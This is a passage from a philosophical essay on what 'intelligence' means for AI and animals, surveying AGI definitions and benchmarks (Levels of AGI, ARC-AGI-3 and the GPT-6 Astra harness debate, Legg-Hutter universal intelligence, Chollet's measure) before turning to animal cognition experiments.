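Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where nearly all the children have parasitic illnesses and treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of these remedies. This knowledge didn't correlate with their scores in abstract reasoning, and the children who knew more about remedies tended to know less English vocabulary. Many families there don't particularly value formal schooling. A girl who neglects school but knows her remedies may therefore be intelligent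 to her uncle and unintelligent to an American teacher, and Curry thinks neither is wrong.

This explains much of the disagreement about chatbots. A mathematician who needs a proof and a nurse who needs somebody to notice that a patient is frightened are judging the same LLM by different problems. But Curry's subject is how people compare one another, and his account would give strange results if it also covered the threshold sense. Suppose a drug made everybody as good at solving problems as the cleverest person alive. Nobody would be smart in Curry's sense, because nobody would be better than their peers, but people would still be able to think.

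Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, argues instead that intelligence is an aptitude, the ability to learn something easily, rather than a competence, the ability to do it well now. Never having learned chess doesn't make a person stupid, and a child's first attempts at calculus can show great intelligence before she properly understands it. Hand defines intelligence as a general aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theorising, by which he means making, judging and using plans, explanations, arguments, stories and the like. Intelligent people pick up such activities easily, just as musical people pick up instruments.

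A test can give people something new to learn and record how fast they learn it, so Hand is too quick to conclude that intelligence tests can't measure intelligence. He argues that a single test shows what people can do but not how hard it was for them to learn it. That distinction is useful for judging LLMs. A model that passes a law exam has trained on more text than a lawyer could read in many lifetimes, so passing is weak evidence of aptitude for law. Playing a newly invented game sensibly after reading its rules would be much better evidence of aptitude.

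Hand's account still involves comparison, since learning something "easily" means learning it more easily than most people do. He also rejects the philosopher John White's suggestion that "intelligence" can mean the innate capacity to acquire abilities, with "non-intelligence" as its opposite. Hand objects that everybody has that capacity, so we could no longer say that Dawn is intelligent and Tim is not. Teachers do need to distinguish Dawn from Tim, but White's sense is useful for discussing machines because it applies to both Dawn and Tim and not to the calculator.

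### Half of humanity

If intelligence required reaching the human median, about half of humanity would lack it, however well people reasoned. Better education would not change this, because it would raise the median too. A lower threshold, such as the first percentile, would still exclude around 80 million people, and 1% of people would fall below it even if everyone reasoned much better.

If only machines had to reach the median, the same below-median performance would count as intelligence in a person but not in a machine. That difference needs a justification. One possible justification is that a machine might produce its answers without any reasoning, as Block's look-up machine does. But this is a reason to examine how the machine works. Raising the pass mark would not rule out such a machine, because a big enough look-up table could reach any pass mark.

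The human median makes more sense as a target for engineers than as a condition for having intelligence. A company that wants software to take over a job needs to know whether the software can do it as well as the people who do it now. Most definitions of AGI set a target of this kind, and they can do so without implying that anyone below it lacks intelligence.

### Levels of AGI

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), ranks AI systems by their performance compared with people and the range of tasks they can do. A "narrow" system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a "general" one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

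| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
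| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

From Level 2 upwards, a program is compared only with adults who have the skill in question. For example, most people can't read Finnish, so even a program that translated it badly would do better than the average human. To be "Competent", the program would have to do as well as the median person who can translate Finnish.

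Morris and colleagues require a general system to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks before they rate it at that level. They don't fix the proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They point out that individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues say that definitions of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, so by performance alone they would be at Level 5 in the narrow column, but the paper puts them at Level 0, as "Non-AI". Morris and colleagues must therefore be using some other criterion to decide what counts as AI, because the percentiles only measure how a system compares with people.

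### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a "well-educated adult" and is at least as proficient in them. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and awards up to 10% for each of ten abilities. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

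| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
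| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's 57% is the share of available marks it earned, not the share of adults it outperformed. Unlike an IQ score, it would stay the same if people improved. The comparison with a well-educated adult affects only which tasks are chosen and how well a system has to do them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this precise choice of comparison class as a strength of the definition. It also distinguishes the psychological theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them, and asks researchers to disclose those decisions. The models tested in 2025 clearly fail the definition's standard, because a system must match the adult across the whole profile and their profiles were very uneven.

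Many people would also fail, because a score of 100% represents what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, could not have scored above 80%, because she would have got zero for visual and auditory processing. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, would have scored close to zero for storing them, although he did better than average on IQ tests.

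These cases show that a system can completely lack one of the ten abilities and still be highly intelligent. They don't refute a definition of AGI, since nobody has to call Keller or Molaison an AGI. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories reflects a serious limitation in a machine meant to work on a project for months, but it is a poor reason to deny that the machine has any intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They advise reporting the scores for all ten abilities, since a system with a total of 90% could still have what they call a form of amnesia.

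### The median on ten abilities at once

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), another framework from Google DeepMind, uses a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each ability, it proposes measuring the percentage of a human sample that an AI system outperforms. One milestone it describes is scoring above the human median on all ten.

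That may sound like a description of an ordinary person, but few people would meet it. By definition, half of people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, so that being good at one made nobody more likely to be good at another, the proportion above the median on all of them would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If the abilities were perfectly correlated, the half of people above the median on one would be above the median on all of them.

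The meaning of "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" lies between the capacity to reason and comparison with the average human. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that best captures this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has largely not referred to this research, which already had a definition of "general intelligence".

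If every pair of ten abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about halfway between independent and identical, about 91% of people would fall below the median on at least one ability. Each score can be modeled as the sum of two parts that vary equally around a median of zero, one common to all ten abilities and one specific to that ability. A person is above the median on everything if all ten specific parts are greater than the common part with its sign reversed. These eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the chance that the reversed common part is the smallest is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

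Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten abilities would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each ability separately but not of all ten together, because most people would beat a system just above the median on at least one ability. If the correlations between abilities are 0.5, such a system would match only about 1 person in 11 on all ten. The calculation is the same as before, with "above" and "below" exchanged.

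A system at the 99th percentile on each of the ten abilities would at least match between about 90% of people (if the abilities were independent, 0.99¹⁰) and 99% (if they were perfectly correlated) on all ten. Probably no human has ever had such a profile.

### Which humans?

These percentiles depend on a *human baseline*, the measured results of a stated group of people on the test given to an AI system. Burnell and colleagues think that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose a sample of adults that represents the population except that everyone in it has finished upper secondary school or the equivalent, because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people usually get from formal education.

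Comparing an AI system with well-educated adults is reasonable for measuring usefulness at work, but it excludes all children and a large share of the world's adults, none of whom lack intelligence. The choice of comparison group can also determine whether a system counts as above or below average. Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a test where all adults average 50 points and university graduates average 65, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. It is at the 84th percentile of adults and the 31st percentile of graduates, so journalists could describe it as either smarter than most people or below average.

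People and machines should also take the test under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Sometimes it makes sense to let people use help they would normally have. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare self-driving cars with people whose cars have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers the machines would replace.

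Definitions of AGI compare AI with anyone from ordinary people to the best in the world. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "weak" AGI for general-purpose AI at about the average human level, and "full" AGI for a system that does roughly all intellectual tasks on its own at expert level or beyond. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many writers' definitions, including one that requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. No person has ever met that standard; even Albert Einstein would have failed it, because many people were better than him at chess or languages.

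### GPT-6 Astra learns new games

Many recent claims about AGI are based on ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet set up. Players get a series of simple games with no explanation of the rules or the goal. They have to work out both by exploring, and plan how to win. The test is much closer to Hand's idea of aptitude than an exam is, because it measures how quickly a player learns something unfamiliar.

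People solved every game in testing, though each person did not necessarily solve all of them. R&D World reports that every leading AI model scored below 1% when the test came out, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 0.5%. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that by September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. With the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. With OpenAI's own "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. The lower score came from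 the highest reasoning setting and cost about $26,000, while the higher cost about $19,000.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, stresses that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 percentage points more than at the highest setting with the standard harness. This shows that the harness matters a lot, but not that it did the thinking. The adapter lets the model keep its own earlier work, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A person who had to rely on a few written notes between moves, as Molaison might have, would probably also do worse.

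The adapter is therefore arguably the fairer condition for comparing a model with people, but it is unfair for comparing models unless the others have something similar. Constantin notes that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

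ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. R&D World adds that this figure comes from a run with the adapter and covers the levels Astra completed, and that Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

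Kamradt limited the claim to the benchmark, and Constantin reports that the foundation is not claiming that Astra is AGI. A near-perfect score isn't enough because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only one family of skills. No single test could show that a system meets this definition, though a low score can show that it doesn't yet. The foundation uses its tests to find what people can still learn more easily than machines, and it makes a new test when machines master one.

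Models have improved further since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in the foundation's competition with 72.56%, according to results released on 4 December. Its program is open source and runs without an internet connection.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it was not unreasonable to believe that we are now in the AGI era, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. He reads Brockman's remark as a claim about when a historical era began, much as someone might date the smartphone era from a first phone that lacked most of what phones do now. He calls Astra "proto-AGI" because he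 sees no evidence yet that it has human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more specifically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Games without instructions hardly test that. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of tasks from professional jobs, and that the ARC scores do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

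Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the ARC result impressive but denies that it is proof of AGI. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and wants to know how robust Astra's ability to model a new environment is. Marcus is a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, and he also helped write the well-educated-adult definition. Chollet was more impressed. According to Pixel Magazine, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, though he still placed it in the future.

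Astra's overall rank among AI models was just as uncertain. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra came clearly first in the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 (66). The two organisations chose and combined their tests differently, and neither method is obviously wrong.

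These people disagree about AGI partly because they disagree about Astra, but largely because they compare it with different groups and on different tasks. Even someone who accepts every score could call Astra AGI under one definition and not under another. Whether a system has any intelligence at all doesn't depend on the definition of AGI. If learning the rules of an unfamiliar game by experiment takes intelligence, then Astra showed some by scoring 62.7%, and a model that solved only a few of the games, in many more moves than a person needs, may have shown some too.

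### Better than every human

Superhuman skill is neither necessary for intelligence, since almost no one is the best in the world at anything, nor sufficient, as the pocket calculator shows. Having several such skills isn't necessarily sufficient either. An ordinary phone from 2010 could beat nearly everyone at arithmetic, spelling, remembering telephone numbers and, with the right program, chess. Few people would have called the phone intelligent, because each program did its own job and none could help with a new one.

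A wide range of skills is better evidence of intelligence when the system also learns tasks that nobody prepared it for, since a collection of fixed procedures can't do that. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are therefore better evidence of intelligence than a calculator's perfect record. This would be true even if Astra had needed twice as many moves as the median human.

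## Measuring intelligence without reference to humans

If learning an unfamiliar game is evidence of intelligence regardless of how well the median human plays it, we might be able to measure a system's intelligence without testing any humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They reject IQ because it only gives a position within a group, which suits machines poorly when some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average machine would keep changing.

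Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. In most of them, someone succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, and the definition doesn't mention people, language or reasoning.

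### The formula

In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Rewards make it possible to test agents that don't understand instructions, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

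An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
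- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has a high K, since no program much shorter than the string would produce it.

Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected answer to "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth.

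### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with invented values of K. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and usually repeats the ones that worked. The other is a program that plays perfect chess and presses buttons at random in any other game.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
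|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the left of two buttons pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating between the buttons pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Learner: 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0/1,024 = 0.325

Chess program: 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.188

The learner comes out well ahead, although it loses every game of chess. Perfect chess adds only about 0.001 to the other agent's score.

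Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. An agent that remembers two steps back ranks higher than both, because it can learn to alternate between actions. An agent that also looks two steps ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide, which earns no reward, to get the ride down. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because its calculations require Kolmogorov complexity (K), which can't be computed. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

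### Choosing a programming language

No general method can compute K, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore proposed a practical substitute in which a tester generates a random sample of environments, runs the agent in each and combines the results.

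Another test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, calculates the difficulty of each question instead of basing it on how many people got it wrong. The calculation uses a version of K that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. One of the easier questions, "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m), has a complexity of 9, and a harder one, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the answer is g), has a complexity of 12.

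Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern. But if "random" meant passing some fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence, since a definition can be correct even if people can only estimate what it defines.

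The choice of programming language is a more serious problem. A program can be short in one language and long in another. For many purposes mathematicians can ignore this, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, and switching languages changes K by no more than that. But every bit halves or doubles a weight, so a translator of just 10 bits could change one by a factor of 1,024. Suppose that in another language chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 5 and 6. The scores become

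Learner: 0.9/32 + 0.8/64 + 0/2 ≈ 0.041

Chess program: 0.5/32 + 0.5/64 + 1/2 ≈ 0.523

Neither agent has changed, but the chess program now scores about thirteen times as much as the learner.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change the order, but expected little difference between reasonably simple languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is a language in which a very short program describes a world where any departure from that policy earns zero reward for ever. Since short programs count most, doing nothing then scores almost as much as any agent can. In another language, AIXI scores close to 0 while the best agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". One could try to allow only natural languages, but they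 report that a serious attempt to identify these failed. One could also require a short translator into some standard language, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

The measure still has some use. No language that programmers use has a very short program for a world that punishes all activity, and under most ordinary choices of language a good learner would score higher than an agent that acts at random. But when two agents are good at different things, as people and machines usually are, their ranking can depend on which language people choose.

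*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler ones more weight. That seems right, because even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in a simple world shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one.

### A stone scores above zero

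Suppose a stone is lying on the left button. In the original example it earns the full reward in the first game and nothing in the others, for a total of 0.25, which is more than the chess program's 0.188. In the full set of environments, an equally simple game in which the right button gives the reward would offset this advantage. But the stone's score would still be above zero, because some environments reward every agent whatever it does. Leike and Hutter point out that every possible agent therefore scores above zero. A positive score doesn't show that something is intelligent in the threshold sense, so using the measure for that requires adding a threshold.

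An agent that understood its surroundings perfectly and tried to earn as little reward as possible would get the lowest score of all, below even a stone, though Leike and Hutter note that earning the least is just as hard as earning the most. The score of an agent that acts at random is an obvious choice of baseline, but this highly capable agent would fall below it.

A high score doesn't require reasoning either. An agent could score almost as well as AIXI by storing a table of what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, much like Block's look-up machine. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it works. Their measure assesses only performance, so anyone who thinks intelligence requires reasoning will also need a criterion for the process that produces it.

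### Learning quickly from little

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring a system's skill at a task is not enough to measure its intelligence, because developers can increase that skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it with abilities that are useful elsewhere. We can't infer the same about a program that became good at chess in some other way.

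Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, a system's score is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the standard the system reaches. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising, also measured as a share of the solution. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that someone would still lack if they had both the original system and the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly.

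Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard. For both, value and skill are 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and prior knowledge is 0.2. If the first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.8, their scores are 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2 and 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although the two play equally well.

On Chollet's measure, a pocket calculator scores about zero at arithmetic because the whole solution is built in, leaving nothing to generalise. A stone also scores zero, because it never acquires a skill. The measure therefore fits the threshold sense much better than universal intelligence does. But it has the same technical problems as universal intelligence, because Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program. He offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. For example, test-makers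 should keep the tasks secret from developers as well as from their systems, and limit how much a system can practise.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and two examples support this doubt. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes an LLM that can no longer change but still answers questions correctly in some subjects, and counts it as intelligent in those subjects. An old mathematician who could no longer pick up new skills but still found elegant proofs would hardly have lost all her intelligence. Chollet might reply that each new proof requires her to adapt to a new problem. That is true, but it means that much of what people call using a skill is also learning.

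### Why Chollet keeps humans in the measure

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence needs a human frame of reference. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't give all environments equal weight. But choosing the weights means deciding which problems matter. Chollet prefers to make that decision openly, and he chooses tasks relevant to humans because they are the only ones we currently know how to assess.

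He also denies that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at packing flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and more or less helpless in four dimensions.

Another reason is fairness. According to the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, people are born expecting the world to contain lasting, solid objects and agents with goals, and with a basic sense of number and space. A machine without this knowledge would be at a disadvantage in most tests, and one with much more would have an unfair advantage. Chollet therefore wants tests to assume only this knowledge, which rules out words and even arrows. He notes that other animals, particularly primates,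 share much of this "human" knowledge.

None of this sets a passing score based on human performance. People choose the tasks and decide what a test-taker should know beforehand, but a system that learned the tasks ten times more slowly than a child would still score above zero. Chollet also sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the upper limit. He adds that we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with ours. That may be true, but it would be a fact about our perception, and the system might still be intelligent.

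### Five kinds of AI

The AI researcher Pei Wang doubts that one measure could suit every AI project. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he distinguishes five kinds of AI, each with its own standard.

| Kind | A system is more intelligent if it ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-AI | resembles the human brain more closely | Computer models of the brain |
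| Behaviour-AI | is harder to tell from a person | The Turing test |
| Capability-AI | solves harder problems | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| Function-AI | has more of the desired cognitive functions | Checklists of abilities |
| Principle-AI | follows a general principle of rationality more closely | Universal intelligence |

It makes sense to ask which of two systems is more intelligent only if one names a standard, but the standard need not be one their designers had in mind. One could give a brain simulation and a Go program the same unfamiliar game and see which learns it faster, and the result would be informative even if neither was designed to learn new games quickly. Wang therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the question makes no sense if the designers meant different things by "intelligence".

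Wang's own view is close to Chollet's. He writes *S*(*t*) for how well a system solves problems at time *t*, and *S*′(*t*) for how fast this is improving. He calls *S* skill and thinks *S*′ is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A calculator's *S* is high for arithmetic but never changes. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, while a person keeps adapting.

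Wang also regards comparison as more basic than measurement. One system can be more intelligent than another even if there is no unit of intelligence, though some pairs may not be comparable. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, sets out a similar distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. "Intelligent or non-intelligent" sorts things into classes, "more intelligent" puts them in order, and IQ assigns them numbers. A concept can be good enough to sort things but not to order them, or to order them but not to assign them numbers. The only number Wang would give a system is the percentage of comparable systems that are less intelligent. Like IQ, this is a norm-referenced score, but its population is machines, and it would change as new ones were built.

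### Railways, reservoirs and fitness

Ryle's question about how much efficiency there is in British Railways challenges all these scales. He compared the railways with a reservoir, where one can work out how much water came from each stream because the streams contribute only water. But nobody could divide the railways' efficiency between nationalisation and electricity in this way. It is just as hard to divide GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games between the model and its harness.

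The philosopher Tim Crane reaches a similar conclusion in an interview, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026). He argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", and that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. Someone who is poor at mathematics may understand other people well, and calling that person emotionally intelligent is a judgement that depends heavily on context. Crane therefore denies that there is a single scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence either.

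Crane uses the word in its comparative sense. He distinguishes thinking from intelligent thinking, and says that people who think unintelligently are still thinking. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether a machine thinks at all. He does deny that current AI systems have minds, but on the separate ground that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once has no single point of view.

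The best defence of measuring intelligence is Chollet's comparison with physical fitness. Like "intelligent", "fit" is an evaluative word, and no single substance or organ makes a person fit. But if researchers had a large group of people run 100 metres, run a marathon, swim and do sit-ups, they would expect the results to correlate, so that a combined score would predict how well someone would do at a new sport. The score would be useful even though the researchers had to decide how to weight the events. Similarly, governments measure inflation with an agreed basket of goods, even though bread and train tickets have no common substance.

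This is a good answer to Ryle for people, because their scores on different mental tests correlate. It is weaker for comparing people with machines, since a calculator's skill at arithmetic predicts nothing about its other abilities. Chollet stresses that human fitness is general only within a narrow range of environments and would be useless on Venus.

Even if there is no single scale of intelligence, Crane's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. A machine that did better than every human at every cognitive task would score higher under any weighting of the tasks, so one could call it more intelligent than people without measuring how much intelligence either has. But a dog and a chess program can't be ranked until somebody decides which tasks count.

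## Intelligence in animals

Biologists call dogs, crows and octopuses intelligent without first ranking them against people or chess programs. A crow that bends a wire into a hook and uses it to lift food out of a tube would score zero on most tests for humans, but few people who watched it would deny that it showed intelligence. Researchers have argued since the nineteenth century about what evidence justifies calling an animal intelligent, and they have learned that an animal can easily seem more or less intelligent than it is.

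### Learning from experience

In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), the naturalist George Romanes proposed a "criterion of mind" (reproduced in Tufts University's *Animal Cognition*). An animal meets it if it can "learn to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" as a result of its own experience. Reflexes and instincts can be elaborate, but animals inherit them, and heredity can't prepare an animal for the particular events of its own life. A rat that avoids a food that once made it ill therefore shows some evidence of mind, while a spider spinning its first web does not.

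Romanes's criterion, learning from experience, sets a low threshold that doesn't depend on how well humans perform. Sea slugs meet it because they stop pulling in their gills when somebody touches them repeatedly without harming them. A junk-mail filter that learns from examples would meet it too, though Romanes had only living things in mind.

Romanes also believed that some animals reason, but his evidence for this was weaker because much of it was stories. One was about his coachman's cat, who opened a door by jumping up and pressing the latch. Romanes supposed that she had watched people open the door and reasoned that if a hand could work the latch, a paw could too.

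The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan owned a fox terrier, Tony, who opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen how this began. Tony used to put his head through the railings in various places to look at the road, and one day his head happened to be under the latch and the gate swung open. It took nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right place. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have explained Tony's behavior as Romanes explained the cat's.

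Under Morgan's canon, published in 1894, nobody should explain an animal's action by a "higher" psychological process, such as reasoning, if a "lower" one, such as learning by trial and error, explains it fairly well. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, distinguishes two readings of this rule. On the stronger reading, which many psychologists follow, we assume the lower process until somebody proves that it can't be enough. On the weaker reading, which Buckner adopts and which is easier to defend, we don't know which process is at work until an experiment distinguishes between them. Tony's three weeks of fumbling remove one reason for thinking that he understood latches, but they don't prove that he never came to understand them.

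Edward Thorndike's 1898 monograph *Animal Intelligence*, which shares its title with Romanes's book, replaced stories with measurements. He shut hungry cats in wooden crates, with food outside and a door that opened when the cat pulled a loop of string or pressed a lever. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it hit the loop by accident, and Thorndike timed each escape. One cat took 160 seconds on the first attempt and 7 seconds on the twenty-fourth, though its times rose and fell repeatedly in between. Thorndike argued that if the cat had suddenly understood the loop, its time would have dropped all at once and stayed low. He concluded that it had only formed an association between the box and the movement that worked.

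The cats met Romanes's criterion, but it is harder to tell from these boxes whether they could reason, because the mechanism was mostly hidden. A person locked in a room with an unexplained piece of string would also have to start by trial and error. To test whether an animal can reason, an experimenter has to give it information from which it could work out the answer.

### Two cups

A simple way to test whether an animal can reason is to hide food in one of two cups, A or B, and show the animal that A is empty. If the animal thinks "the food is in A or B, and it isn't in A, so it is in B", it has made an inference by exclusion, which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism.

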